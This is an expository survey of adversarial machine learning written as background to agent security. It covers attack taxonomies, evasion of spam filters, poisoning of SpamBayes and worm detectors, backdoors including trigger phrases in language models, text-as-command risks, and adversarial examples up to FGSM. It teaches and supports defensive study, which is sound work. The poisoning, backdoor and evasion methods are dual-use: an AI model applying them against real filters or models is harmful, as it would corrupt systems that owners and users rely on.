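# Data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial inputs: the background to agent security

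## Learning systems and the ways to attack them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to attack programs that learn from data and how to build them to withstand attack. These programs get their rules from examples instead of from a programmer, which gives attackers openings that ordinary software does not have. An attacker can tamper with the examples, the numbers that store what the program has learned, or the inputs it receives in use.

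*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few words could get spam past a filter. Similar attacks on image-recognition networks made the subject popular ten years later. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. It also notes that widely used learning algorithms have no proof of security, so most defences rest on experiments and may fail against better attacks.

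### A small classifier

Take an email filter that looks at only two things in a message: how many times the word "prize" occurs, and how many times "meeting" does. Call these counts x₁ and x₂. The filter computes a score,

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b,

and turns it into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which climbs from 0 towards 1 as z grows. If p is above one half, the message goes to the spam folder. The numbers w₁, w₂ and b are the filter's parameters, also called weights. This method is logistic regression, which the lecture slides *Logistic Regression* describe as the foundation of neural networks. A large neural network has billions of parameters where the filter has three, but the vocabulary carries over.

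To set the parameters, the designer collects training examples, in this case old emails, each labeled 1 for spam or 0 for legitimate. A loss function measures how far the filter's output is from the label. For a spam message the loss is −ln p, which is close to zero when the filter correctly outputs a p near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. For a legitimate message the loss is −ln(1 − p).

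Suppose all three parameters start at zero, so that every message gets p = 0.5. The designer feeds in a spam message that contains "prize" twice and doesn't contain "meeting". The loss is 0.69. The gradient is the list of slopes that show how the loss would change if each parameter rose a little. For this classifier, the slope for each weight is (p − y) times the matching count, where y is the label, and the slope for b is p − y. The slopes here are −1 for w₁, 0 for w₂ and −0.5 for b. Training moves each parameter a short way against its slope. With a step size of 0.5, w₁ becomes 0.5 and b becomes 0.25. The filter now gives the same message a probability of 0.78, and the loss drops to 0.25. Repeating this over thousands of messages is gradient descent, and nearly all modern models learn by some version of it.

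Suppose training ends with w₁ = 1.5, w₂ = −2 and b = −0.5. In the second phase, called deployment, the designer freezes these values and runs the filter on new, unlabeled mail.

An attacker who can change only the new mail can still get spam past the filter, which is called an evasion attack. A spam message with two uses of "prize" scores 2.5, a spam probability of 0.92. If the sender adds the word "meeting" twice, the score falls to −1.5 and the probability to 0.18, and the message lands in the inbox. The attacker can also use the gradient to choose which words to change. Biggio and Roli explain that the gradient of a classifier's output with respect to its *input* gives the direction in which the output changes fastest. For the filter's score, that gradient is the pair of weights, 1.5 and −2, so adding one "meeting" lowers the score by 2, while deleting one "prize" lowers it by 1.5.

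Now suppose the attacker can add a message to the training set that contains "meeting" three times and is labelled "spam". The trained filter gives it a spam probability of about 0.0015, so the error is almost as large as it can be. A single step of the same size as before moves w₂ from −2 to about −0.5 and b from −0.5 to about 0. The spam probability of a legitimate email that mentions one meeting rises from 0.08 to 0.38. Further training on correctly labelled mail would move the parameters back, so experiments are needed to find how much poisoned data causes lasting damage.

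Both attacks break the assumption that future data will follow the same distribution as the training data, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues call stationarity in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). Under this assumption, a designer can expect a model with low loss on old examples to make few errors on new ones. Filters that keep retraining on incoming mail relax the assumption so that they can follow slow changes, but this also gives an attacker repeated chances to steer the changes. Barreno and colleagues warn that gradual steering may be hard to notice.

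Language models learn in the same way on a far larger scale. Developers pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The label is the token that came next in the text. They then post-train the model on smaller collections of good answers and human preferences, often with reinforcement learning, so that it follows instructions and declines harmful requests. An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the actions the model chooses (such as opening a web page or running code), and feeds the results back to the model.

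### Three axes, from 2006

Barreno and colleagues, then at the University of California, Berkeley, published the first systematic classification of attacks on learning systems. Their running example was a network intrusion detector, which classifies traffic as "normal" or "intrusion". Such a detector can err by letting an intrusion through (a false negative) or by flagging harmless traffic (a false positive). The paper sorts attacks along three axes.

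Influence describes whether the attacker can alter training. A *causative* attack does so through control over training data, while an *exploratory* attack only probes or analyses the finished detector.

The security violation is the kind of harm an attack causes. An attack on *integrity* gets intrusions classified as normal. An attack on *availability* produces so many false positives and false negatives that the detector becomes useless, and an administrator may switch it off.

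The paper treats specificity as a continuous range from *targeted* to *indiscriminate*. A targeted attacker needs one particular intrusion to pass, while an indiscriminate attacker can use any intrusion that does.

Three axes with two options each give eight classes of attack. Mis-training the detector to ignore one known exploit is causative, targeted and against integrity. Feeding it data that makes it reject legitimate web connections in general is causative, indiscriminate and against availability. Evading the email filter, as in the example above, is exploratory and against integrity.

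The scheme changed slightly in later papers. In the journal version, *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) tied availability mainly to false positives. This more clearly separates availability attacks, which keep legitimate inputs out, from integrity attacks, which let harmful ones in. A year later, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added a third kind of harm, to privacy, in which the attacker uses a model's responses to work out confidential information. They acknowledged that the 2006 scheme had missed it.

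Huang and colleagues also modeled the contest as a game. The defender picks a learning algorithm, and the attacker picks one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the data the model will later work on. The algorithm trains a model on the first set, and the model is then applied to the second. In an exploratory attack the attacker uses only the second procedure, while in a causative attack the attacker may use both and coordinate them.

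### What the attacker knows and can change

The three axes barely cover how much the attacker knows. The 2006 paper assumed, as security engineers usually do, that the learning algorithm is public, and doubted that keeping the training set secret would help much. That is a prudent default, but testing a system requires a more detailed threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change.

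*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) describes an attacker in more detail, by goal, knowledge and capability. It takes the goal from the Berkeley axes. Knowledge covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters and any feedback from the classifier. Capability covers how many training or test samples the attacker controls, which features the attacker can alter, and by how much. Real applications limit these alterations because, for example, disguised malware must still work.

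Biggio and Roli expressed the scheme as one optimisation problem. The attacker starts with a set of samples D and may change it to any D′ in the set of allowed modifications Φ(D). Given knowledge θ, the attacker looks for the D′ that maximises an objective A(D′, θ). For evasion, D′ is an altered input and A measures the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer. For poisoning, D′ is a batch of training examples and A measures the damage to the model that learns from them.

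The contents of θ give the field some of its most common terms:

- In a *white-box* attack the attacker knows everything, including the parameters.
- In a *grey-box* attack the attacker typically knows the features and the type of algorithm but has neither the training data nor the parameters. The usual way round this is to collect similar data, train a surrogate model, craft the attack against that and hope that it transfers.
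- In a *black-box* attack the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs.

Researchers run white-box attacks because they show the worst case, even though few companies give attackers their models' parameters. Biggio and Roli question the claim that black-box attackers know nothing. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that it learned from pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels. Without some knowledge of this kind, the attacker would not know what to alter.

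They also recommend testing at increasing attack strength and plotting accuracy against the size of the allowed change. One classifier may score higher than another on clean data but collapse under a weaker attack, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show this.

The word "targeted" regularly causes confusion because it has two meanings. In the 2006 scheme, a targeted attack is aimed at particular samples. Other researchers use the word for an attack in which the attacker picks *which* wrong answer the model gives. Biggio and Roli keep the two apart by calling the second property error specificity. The NIST document uses the first sense for poisoning and the second for evasion.

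### The NIST taxonomy

The current reference is NIST's AI 100-2 E2025, published in March 2025. People from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the American and British government AI institutes wrote it. It has no legal force and is meant to give engineers and security staff a common language.

Vassilev and colleagues first divide systems into predictive and generative AI. A predictive system gives a label or a number, as the email filter does. A generative system produces text, images or other content. Within each branch, they classify attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive AI, the goals are the familiar ones of breaking availability, integrity or privacy. They divide capabilities more finely than earlier schemes did, into control over training data, the model, inputs at deployment or source code, and access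 to the model through queries. They also include "label limit", which covers cases where the attacker can supply training examples but somebody else labels them. Poisoning under that restriction is a clean-label attack.

The generative branch adds the attacker goal of misuse, which means getting around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its output. It also adds a capability, control over resources that a model reads while working, such as web pages and documents. This control matters because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so text in a document can act as a command. It is less clear whether the older classes still fit an agent that reads such text and stores it for later.

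The main classes of attack on a model's behaviour compare as follows.

| Class | What the attacker changes | When | To what end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The input to a trained model | Deployment | A wrong answer on that input |
| Availability poisoning | Training examples, their labels, or both | Training | A model that does worse on inputs in general |
| Targeted poisoning | Training examples | Training | Errors on a few chosen inputs, which the attacker leaves unaltered |
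| Backdoor | Usually training examples, and later an input that carries the trigger | Training and deployment | Hidden behaviour when the trigger is present, normal behaviour otherwise |
| Model poisoning | Parameters, training updates, code or files | During training, or before the model reaches its user | General degradation, errors on chosen inputs, or a backdoor |

The email filter shows how a backdoor differs from other kinds of poisoning. Suppose the filter has a third feature, which counts a word that never appears in ordinary mail. An attacker plants training messages that contain the word and are labelled "legitimate", and training gives the word a strongly negative weight. The filter still passes every normal test, because the test messages don't contain the word. Months later, the attacker puts the word in a spam message, and the filter lets it through.

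Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training data and test data. This applies to backdoors planted through poisoned examples. They also note that an attacker who controls the source code can plant one, particularly where a company has outsourced its training. Even then, the backdoor has no effect until an input contains the trigger, whether the attacker puts it there or an ordinary user types it by accident.

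The rows of the table overlap. Model poisoning is defined by the attacker's method, while availability poisoning and targeted poisoning are defined by the attacker's goal, so one attack can belong in two rows. Model poisoning is most common in federated learning, where a server combines model updates from many participants and a dishonest participant can send a harmful one. Targeted poisoning and backdoors can also overlap. One example of targeted poisoning in the generative branch is a language model that produces bad summaries whenever a query contains a certain phrase, which fits the definition of a backdoor equally well.

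Privacy attacks fall outside all five classes because they reveal information about a model or its training data without corrupting the model. In membership inference, the attacker determines whether a particular record was in the training set. In model extraction, the attacker works out the model's architecture or parameters from its answers to queries. Extraction can also help with an evasion attack, because an attacker who has recovered the parameters, or a close copy of the model, can use white-box methods against a system that was meant to be a black box.

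## The first attacks, on spam filters and worm detectors

### A limit on corrupted training data

Theorists studied corrupted training data well before anyone published an attack on a spam filter. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993; first presented in 1988) considers an algorithm that learns to separate two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, from examples of each. Each training example is genuine unless, with probability β, an adversary supplies it, in which case it can be anything. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of genuine examples and the algorithm's internal state.

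The algorithm must still find, with high probability, a classifier whose error rate on genuine examples of each class is below a target r. Kearns and Li proved that, for nearly any kind of rule worth learning, no algorithm can guarantee this unless β, the fraction of corrupt examples, is below r/(1 + r). Guaranteeing 90 percent accuracy therefore requires that fewer than about 9 percent of the examples be corrupt.

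The proof constructs two worlds that produce the same training data. Suppose that in world A a tenth of all spam is about loans and a tenth of all legitimate mail is about travel, while in world B the two topics are swapped. The rest of the mail is the same in both. In world A the adversary adds travel messages to the spam examples and loan messages to the legitimate ones. If β is 1/11, genuine loan messages make up 10/11 × 1/10 = 1/11 of the spam examples, and the planted travel messages make up another 1/11. In world B the adversary does the reverse and produces the same mixture. The algorithm cannot distinguish the two worlds, and a wrong guess misclassifies a tenth of each class. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the new examples come in the same mixture.

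Random mistakes do far less harm than an adversary's corruptions. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy when labels are flipped at random, at any rate below one half. Against an adversary, the error rate still essentially can't be pushed below the corruption rate.

Kearns and Li also found that the limit can be much lower when an algorithm learns from only one of the two classes. For rules of the form "all of these features must be present", with n possible features and a target error rate of r, the tolerable rate of corrupted examples falls below r/(n − 1). With 101 features and a target of 90 percent accuracy, this bound is one example in a thousand.

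This paper's result is about poisoning, because the adversary corrupts training examples and does not change the test inputs. The NIST taxonomy, however, lists the paper in its history of evasion attacks.

### Good words

Practical work began with evasion. The most popular spam filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, which gives each word a weight equal to the logarithm of how many times more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and compares the total with a threshold.

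Suppose a filter has a threshold of 0 and, with some invented weights, gives a spam message a score of +3. The words "agenda", "minutes", "regards" and "Thursday" each have a weight of −1, which means each is about 2.7 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. If the spammer adds three of them, the score drops to 0, which is the threshold. Adding the fourth lowers it to −1, and the message reaches the inbox with its sales pitch unchanged.

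Paul Graham, an early champion of Bayesian filtering, argued in 2002 that it was close to impossible for spammers to find the words that a person's filter would treat as most innocent. He reasoned that these are the names of friends and the terms the person uses at work, which differ from person to person, and a spammer has no way to know them.

John Graham-Cumming tested the idea on POPFile, his own free spam filter, and presented the results in 2004. As Graham-Cumming (2006) recounts in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, adding random words to a short spam message got only 0.04 percent of the altered messages through. He then gave the attacker feedback by putting a remote image in each message that revealed whether it had arrived. He trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in the messages that did. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would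 get a spam message through. Blocking remote images stops this attack.

Attackers also had an easier source of words. In a 2004 mailing-list post, *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming reported that around 40 percent of the uncommon words appearing near his email address in public were "pure ham", ham being the usual name for legitimate mail. This weakens Graham's argument, since a program that harvests addresses from web pages could easily collect the surrounding words too.

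### Filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the contest between spammer and filter as a game with explicit gains and losses. In the simplest version, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses 1 point for each added word. The spammer's best strategy is to find the change that gets a message past the filter for the fewest points, and to make it only if the loss is smaller than the gain. If the spammer can only add words, this means starting with the word the filter most strongly associates with legitimate mail, then adding the next strongest, and so on until the message gets through.

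The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages, and it missed all 481 once the spammer could add words.

For each incoming message, their improved filter works out which spam messages a spammer would have turned into this one, and adds their probabilities to the probability of seeing the message as spam. It therefore treats an innocent-looking message as suspicious if the message would also be a convenient disguise for spam. This filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. It did less well when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 messages compared with the ordinary filter's 408.

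These results depend on strong assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs, the spammer knows the original filter's parameters, and nobody has tampered with the training data. The spammer also believes that the filter is still the ordinary one. The figure of 93 therefore doesn't measure how well the filter would do against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence.

Dalvi and colleagues ran a version with repeated rounds, in which the spammer fitted a new naive Bayes model to the current filter's decisions and attacked that model. The improved filter beat the ordinary one in every round, but the contest never settled. Words that the spammer overused stopped counting as innocent, and once the spammer dropped them, they counted as innocent again.

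### How many queries an attacker needs

A real spammer rarely knows a filter's weights, but may be able to open an account that the filter protects and send test messages to it. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how many test messages a spammer needs to find a disguise that gets past the filter while changing the spam nearly as little as possible.

The attacker has an ideal spam message and one legitimate message that passes the filter, and wants a message that passes while differing from the ideal in as few words as possible. The attacker starts from the legitimate message and removes its differences from the ideal one at a time, keeping each removal that the filter still lets through. Next, the attacker tries to replace any two remaining differences with a single new one. When neither step works any longer, the message has at most twice as many differences as the closest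 message to the ideal that passes. If a passing message had fewer than half as many, one of its differences would lower the filter's spam score by more than the two weakest differences in the current message combined, so a replacement would still be possible.

The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of words. This is surprising because Lowd and Meek also proved that it is NP-hard to determine whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision. No efficient general method is known for that problem, but the attacker can succeed without complete knowledge of the filter.

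They tried the method on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The typical disguise needed at most 17 percent more word changes than the best one, and the worst needed 50 percent more. With a list of 1,000 common words, the median attack took about 25,000 queries against naive Bayes and 10,000 against a maximum entropy filter, which is the same kind of model as the logistic regression in the earlier email example. These figures exclude the 16 percent of naive Bayes runs and 28 percent of maximum entropy runs in which the search found no word to start from.

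Making that many queries is hardly worthwhile for one message, but a spammer can reuse a good list of words millions of times. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2005, Lowd and Meek measured how many words it takes to get half of all blocked spam past each filter.

| How the attacker finds the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess from public texts, no queries | 112 words | 149 words |
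| First good words found by testing | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

The guesses came from comparing word frequencies in news articles, ordinary English and online discussions with those in an archive of spam. Adding random dictionary words made the filter more likely to block a message, probably because so much spam already contained them. To find good words by testing, the attacker constructs a message that the filter only just blocks, then adds dictionary words to it one at a time and notes which ones get it through.

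The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two, missing 31 percent fewer spam messages at the same rate of false alarms. But nine words were enough to get spam past it, because it had given very large negative weights to some words, and an attacker who can query the filter looks for such words.

Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. Their attacks cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63 and almost 100 percent. After they retrained the filters on a batch that included disguised spam, the filters blocked about as much as before. The experiment didn't let the attacker look for new words after the retraining, so it doesn't show whether filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

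### Retraining as an opening

Retraining also lets an attacker change the filter itself. Suppose the filter with the invented weights was trained on 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages. "Agenda", "minutes", "regards" and "Thursday" each occurred in 37 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones, so each has a weight of ln(0.037/0.1), or about −1.

An attacker now sends 100 junk messages that contain all four words. The owner correctly marks them as spam and retrains the filter. "Agenda" then appears in 137 of 1,100 spam messages, and its weight rises to about +0.22, as do the weights of the other three.

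A message from a colleague that contains the four words and "discount", which had a weight of +1.5, scored −2.5 before the attack. It now scores about +2.4 and goes to the spam folder, although nobody has altered it. The attacker changed the filter, using less than 5 percent of the training mail, whereas the spammer in the evasion attack changed only a message. The retraining also stopped the good-word attack, because the four words no longer lower a score. An owner who retrains to stop evasion can end up blocking legitimate mail.

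### Worms that mislead their detectors

Some of the first detailed poisoning attacks targeted systems for stopping worms, programs that spread by themselves from one computer to another. A signature generator collects suspicious network traffic and extracts recurring strings of bytes, so that a firewall can block any traffic that contains them. A worm's author can vary most of its bytes from copy to copy, but a few usually have to stay fixed for the break-in to work. Polygraph, a system published in 2005, was designed to find these fixed bytes.

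In its simplest form, Polygraph keeps only the strings that occur in every suspicious sample, so a single stray sample can ruin the signature. Kearns and Li found that an algorithm learning this kind of rule from one class can tolerate only a small share of bad samples. Polygraph therefore sorts the samples into clusters first, and its designers reported that it could work even when 80 percent of the suspicious pool was noise.

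*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) showed that 50 percent noise was enough to mislead Polygraph if the attacker designed the noise. The attacker sends a decoy with every copy of the worm. The decoy lacks the worm's fixed bytes but shares some random strings with that copy. Polygraph builds its clusters by repeatedly merging the pair of samples whose common strings are least likely to match innocent traffic. The random strings are longer and more numerous than the fixed bytes, so they are even less likely to match. Polygraph therefore pairs each worm with its decoy instead of with another worm, and the resulting signature is useless against the next copy.

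The decoys work only because the system mislabels them as worms. Better labelling would exclude them. For example, a defender could run a program under close observation to see whether the traffic takes control of it. But Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Paragraph* (2006) that an attacker can prevent learning even when every label is correct, in what was later called a clean-label attack.

Their "red herring" attack adds unnecessary strings to the worm itself. Suppose there are α such strings and each copy of the worm includes each of them with probability p. After s samples, about αpˢ of the strings have appeared in every sample by chance, so the signature requires them all. A new copy evades the signature unless it contains all of these strings, which happens with probability p raised to the power αpˢ. With 400 strings and p = 0.995, about 70 percent of new copies get through after 100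 samples, and 15 percent after 500, but the worm keeps spreading while the defender collects the extra samples. Newsome and colleagues calculated that such attacks could let a worm reach 33 percent of vulnerable machines, where Polygraph would otherwise have stopped it at 0.5 percent.

Other systems of this type shared Polygraph's weakness. In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved limits on how quickly any such system can learn a correct signature when an adversary is working against it.

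### Poisoning SpamBayes

In an early experiment, Graham-Cumming tried to poison a spam filter by flooding it with spam messages that each contained one made-up word, which was meant to dilute the filter's statistics. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 out of 3,417 real spam messages delivered, and concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or easy to defeat. He also described a more worrying result from 2004, in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam a filter learned from. In one test, the share of flagged messages that really were spam fell from 84 to 67 percent.

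Nelson, Barreno and colleagues developed this second approach against SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). Most of the researchers belonged to the Berkeley group that produced the 2006 classification of attacks, and under that classification, their attacks are causative attacks on availability. The attacker can send mail that the filter will later train on, but can't control its label, which is always spam, or freely choose its headers.

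SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Leaving aside a smoothing step, the score is

P(w) = f_S / (f_S + f_H),

where f_S is the fraction of spam messages in the training set that contain the word w, and f_H is the same fraction for legitimate messages. The filter combines the most telling scores in a message and labels it legitimate, unsure or spam.

In the dictionary attack, each attack email contains tens of thousands of words. Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a word that appears in 20 of the legitimate messages and 2 of the spam messages has a spam score of 0.09. After 101 attack emails are added and labelled as spam, the word appears in 103 spam messages and its score rises to 0.83. A word that appears in 2,000 legitimate and 500 spam messages only moves from 0.20 to 0.23. The attack therefore harms the filter mainly by raising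 the scores of rarer words that used to mark a message as legitimate.

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a training set of 10,000 emails, drawn from a collection based on real Enron mail. Adding 101 attack emails, about 1 percent of the total, each containing 90,000 words taken from online discussions, caused the filter to misclassify 36 percent of legitimate messages. Words from an ordinary English dictionary did less damage because such a dictionary lacks slang and common misspellings. The 1 percent figure understates the size of the attack, since the attack emails were enormous. At 2 percent of messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

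The focused attack blocks one particular message. In an example from Nelson and colleagues, a contractor wants to keep rival bids from reaching a customer. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the competing firms, their products and their staff, and the filter learns to treat these names as signs of spam. The researchers tested the attack on 20 target messages and a clean inbox of 5,000 emails, using 300 attack emails. When the attacker could guess only 30 percent of the words in the target, the filter changed its classification of 60 percent of the targets. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, it misclassified the target 32 percent of the time.

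Both attacks follow from the same reasoning. Raising the score of one word in SpamBayes doesn't lower the score of any other word in the attack, and a higher word score never makes a message look less like spam. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include every possible word, while one who knows the target message needs only the words in it. Nelson and colleagues didn't work out the best attack under a limit on length. Later researchers used optimisation to compute damaging training examples directly, first for support vector machines, a type of classifier.

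It is less clear whether spammers were using any of these attacks. In a mailing-list post titled *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) wrote that the dictionary attack closely resembled the one in the 2004 report, and that Mason had not seen spammers use it. About ten years later, Google reported large attempts to skew Gmail's filter.

### Rejecting harmful examples

Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. One recalculated the cutoffs between legitimate, unsure and spam from the training data, on the theory that a dictionary attack raises the scores of all messages but leaves their order mostly intact. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails were only 1 percent of the inbox, so users would have had to sort it themselves.

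The other defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new message before the filter learns from it. The defender draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from existing mail, trains one filter with the new message and one without it, and compares their errors on the validation messages. The defender repeats this five times with different samples, averages the results, and discards the message if it caused too many extra errors. The training sets are small so that a single message has a measurable effect.

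In tests of this defense against the dictionary attack, every attack email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while none of the 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between these values caught all the attack emails without rejecting any ordinary spam.

RONI couldn't distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam. A focused attack changes the scores of words in a message that hasn't arrived yet, and the validation messages may contain few of those words. The defender would need validation messages similar to the target, but only the attacker knows the target. Nelson and colleagues left this as an open problem.

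## Adversarial examples: small input changes that alter a model's answer

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err, often too slightly for anyone to notice. An image has thousands of pixels, each with a range of possible values, so an attacker can change all of them by amounts too small to see. A spammer who adds good words to a message, by contrast, leaves a visible trace, because each word is either there or not.

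### The definition

Suppose a model with parameters θ receives an input x with the correct label y, and L(θ, x, y) is its loss. An attacker who can add a change δ to the input tries to solve

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat most earlier attacks as attempts to solve the same problem. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the loss L small, while the attacker keeps θ fixed and looks for a change δ to the input x that makes the loss large. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, can't exceed the perturbation budget ε. If the model labels x correctly and x + δ wrongly, x + δ is an adversarial example. There may not be one if ε is small enough. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t minimises L(θ, x + δ, t) instead, which is what "targeted" attack usually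 means in this part of the field.

Three norms are common, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain:

- L₀ counts the pixels that changed.
- L₂ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

In a grey image of 784 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L₀ of 784, an L₂ of 2.8 and an L∞ of 0.1. Changing one pixel by 0.9 gives an L₀ of 1 and an L₂ and L∞ of 0.9. An attack can therefore be tiny in one norm and large in another, so a claim that a model resists attack means little without the norm and the budget.

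The budget stands in for the condition that a person would still give the original answer. Carlini and Wagner accept that no norm matches human perception perfectly. If the budget is too large, the condition fails. For example, Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that reported 70 percent accuracy with an L∞ budget of 0.7, even though an attacker who can change each pixel by just over 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey.

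Adversarial examples differ from ordinary errors, random noise and unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary error occurs on an unaltered input that nobody chose in order to cause it. Random noise alters the input without regard to the model, and it reduces accuracy much less than an adversarial change of the same size. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51 percent right. Changes about one-sixteenth as large, computed for a particular network, reduced its accuracy to zero. An unfamiliar input is unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a digit classifier, which has to answer with some digit. An adversarial example usually lies very close to a familiar input that the model gets right.

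### Two discoveries in 2013

Two groups found such inputs independently in 2013. The first came from research on spam and malware, where earlier evasion attacks mostly targeted linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as the email filter does. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) extended these attacks to any classifier whose score has a computable gradient.

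The attacker starts with a malicious sample and repeatedly moves it a short way in the direction that most reduces the classifier's "malicious" score. If the sample moves beyond a set distance from the original, the attacker pulls it back to that distance. The attacker continues after the label changes, because a defender could slightly adjust the threshold and catch a sample that barely passes.

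In a demonstration on handwritten digits, the attack turned a "3" into an image that a classifier labelled "7", though the image hardly looked like a 7. A more practical test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The detectors counted about 100 kinds of structural keyword in each file. Removing content from a PDF can break it, so the attacker could only add keywords. With 5 to 10 additions, the attack nearly always got past a linear detector set to flag 0.5 percent of harmless files by mistake. It did almost as well when the attacker didn't know the detector's parameters and trained a surrogate detector on just 100 samples.

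Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade. Their scores were almost flat far from the boundary between the two classes, so the gradient gave attackers no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues then added a second term to the attacker's objective that favors samples resembling known harmless files. Evasion rates rose, which showed that the networks had seemed robust partly because the first attack was weak. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits these experiments with the first evidence that attackers could evade non-linear malware detectors in use.

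The second discovery came from researchers studying what image networks learn. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that would give an image x a chosen label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ such that the model labels x + r as l, with every pixel of x + r in the valid range.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported adversarial examples for every image and network it tested, usually hard to tell from the originals by eye. In one set of pictures, the image network AlexNet labelled every altered image an ostrich.

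They also found that adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that one computed for one model also fools another, so the flaws weren't just accidents of one training run. They trained two digit classifiers of the same design on separate halves of the training images. Changes computed for the first network made the second misclassify 5.9 percent of images, compared with 2.4 percent for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged both kinds of change by a little over half, the error rates were 43 and 2.7 percent.

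Biggio and colleagues limited how much the input could change and shifted the model's score as far as possible within that limit, while Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong answer and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. Later attacks follow one approach or the other. The attacker's constraints also differ, because a malicious PDF has to keep working but doesn't have to look like the original, whereas the altered photographs had to look unchanged.

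### One step along the gradient

Szegedy and colleagues' search for adversarial examples was slow. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found a much faster method by first considering a linear model.

Take a classifier with 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a 100-by-100 grey image, and a score z = w·x + b. Suppose the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01 and the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε = 0.01, or about 2.5 of the 255 steps between black and white. The best attack raises every pixel that has a positive weight and lowers every pixel that has a negative one. Each pixel then adds 0.01 times the size of its weight to the score, and the total shift is

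0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.

If z was −0.5, it is now 0.5, and the corresponding probability has risen from 0.38 to 0.62. The label has flipped, although no pixel has changed by more than 1 percent of its range.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each of the 10,000 weights is 0.01 in size and each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000, or 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved. An attacker who changes each of n inputs by ε produces a shift of εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. This shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of random noise grows only with the square root of that number.

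A deep network isn't linear, but its loss is roughly linear over a short enough distance. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A small change δ raises the loss by about g·δ, and if no pixel may move by more than ε, the best choice is to move each one by the full ε in the direction of its own slope. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

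For three pixels with slopes of 0.5, −2 and 0.1 and a budget of 0.01, the changes are +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, and the loss rises by about 0.026. Only the sign of each slope affects the change to its pixel. The attacker computes the gradient only once, which takes about as much compute as a single training step on that image.

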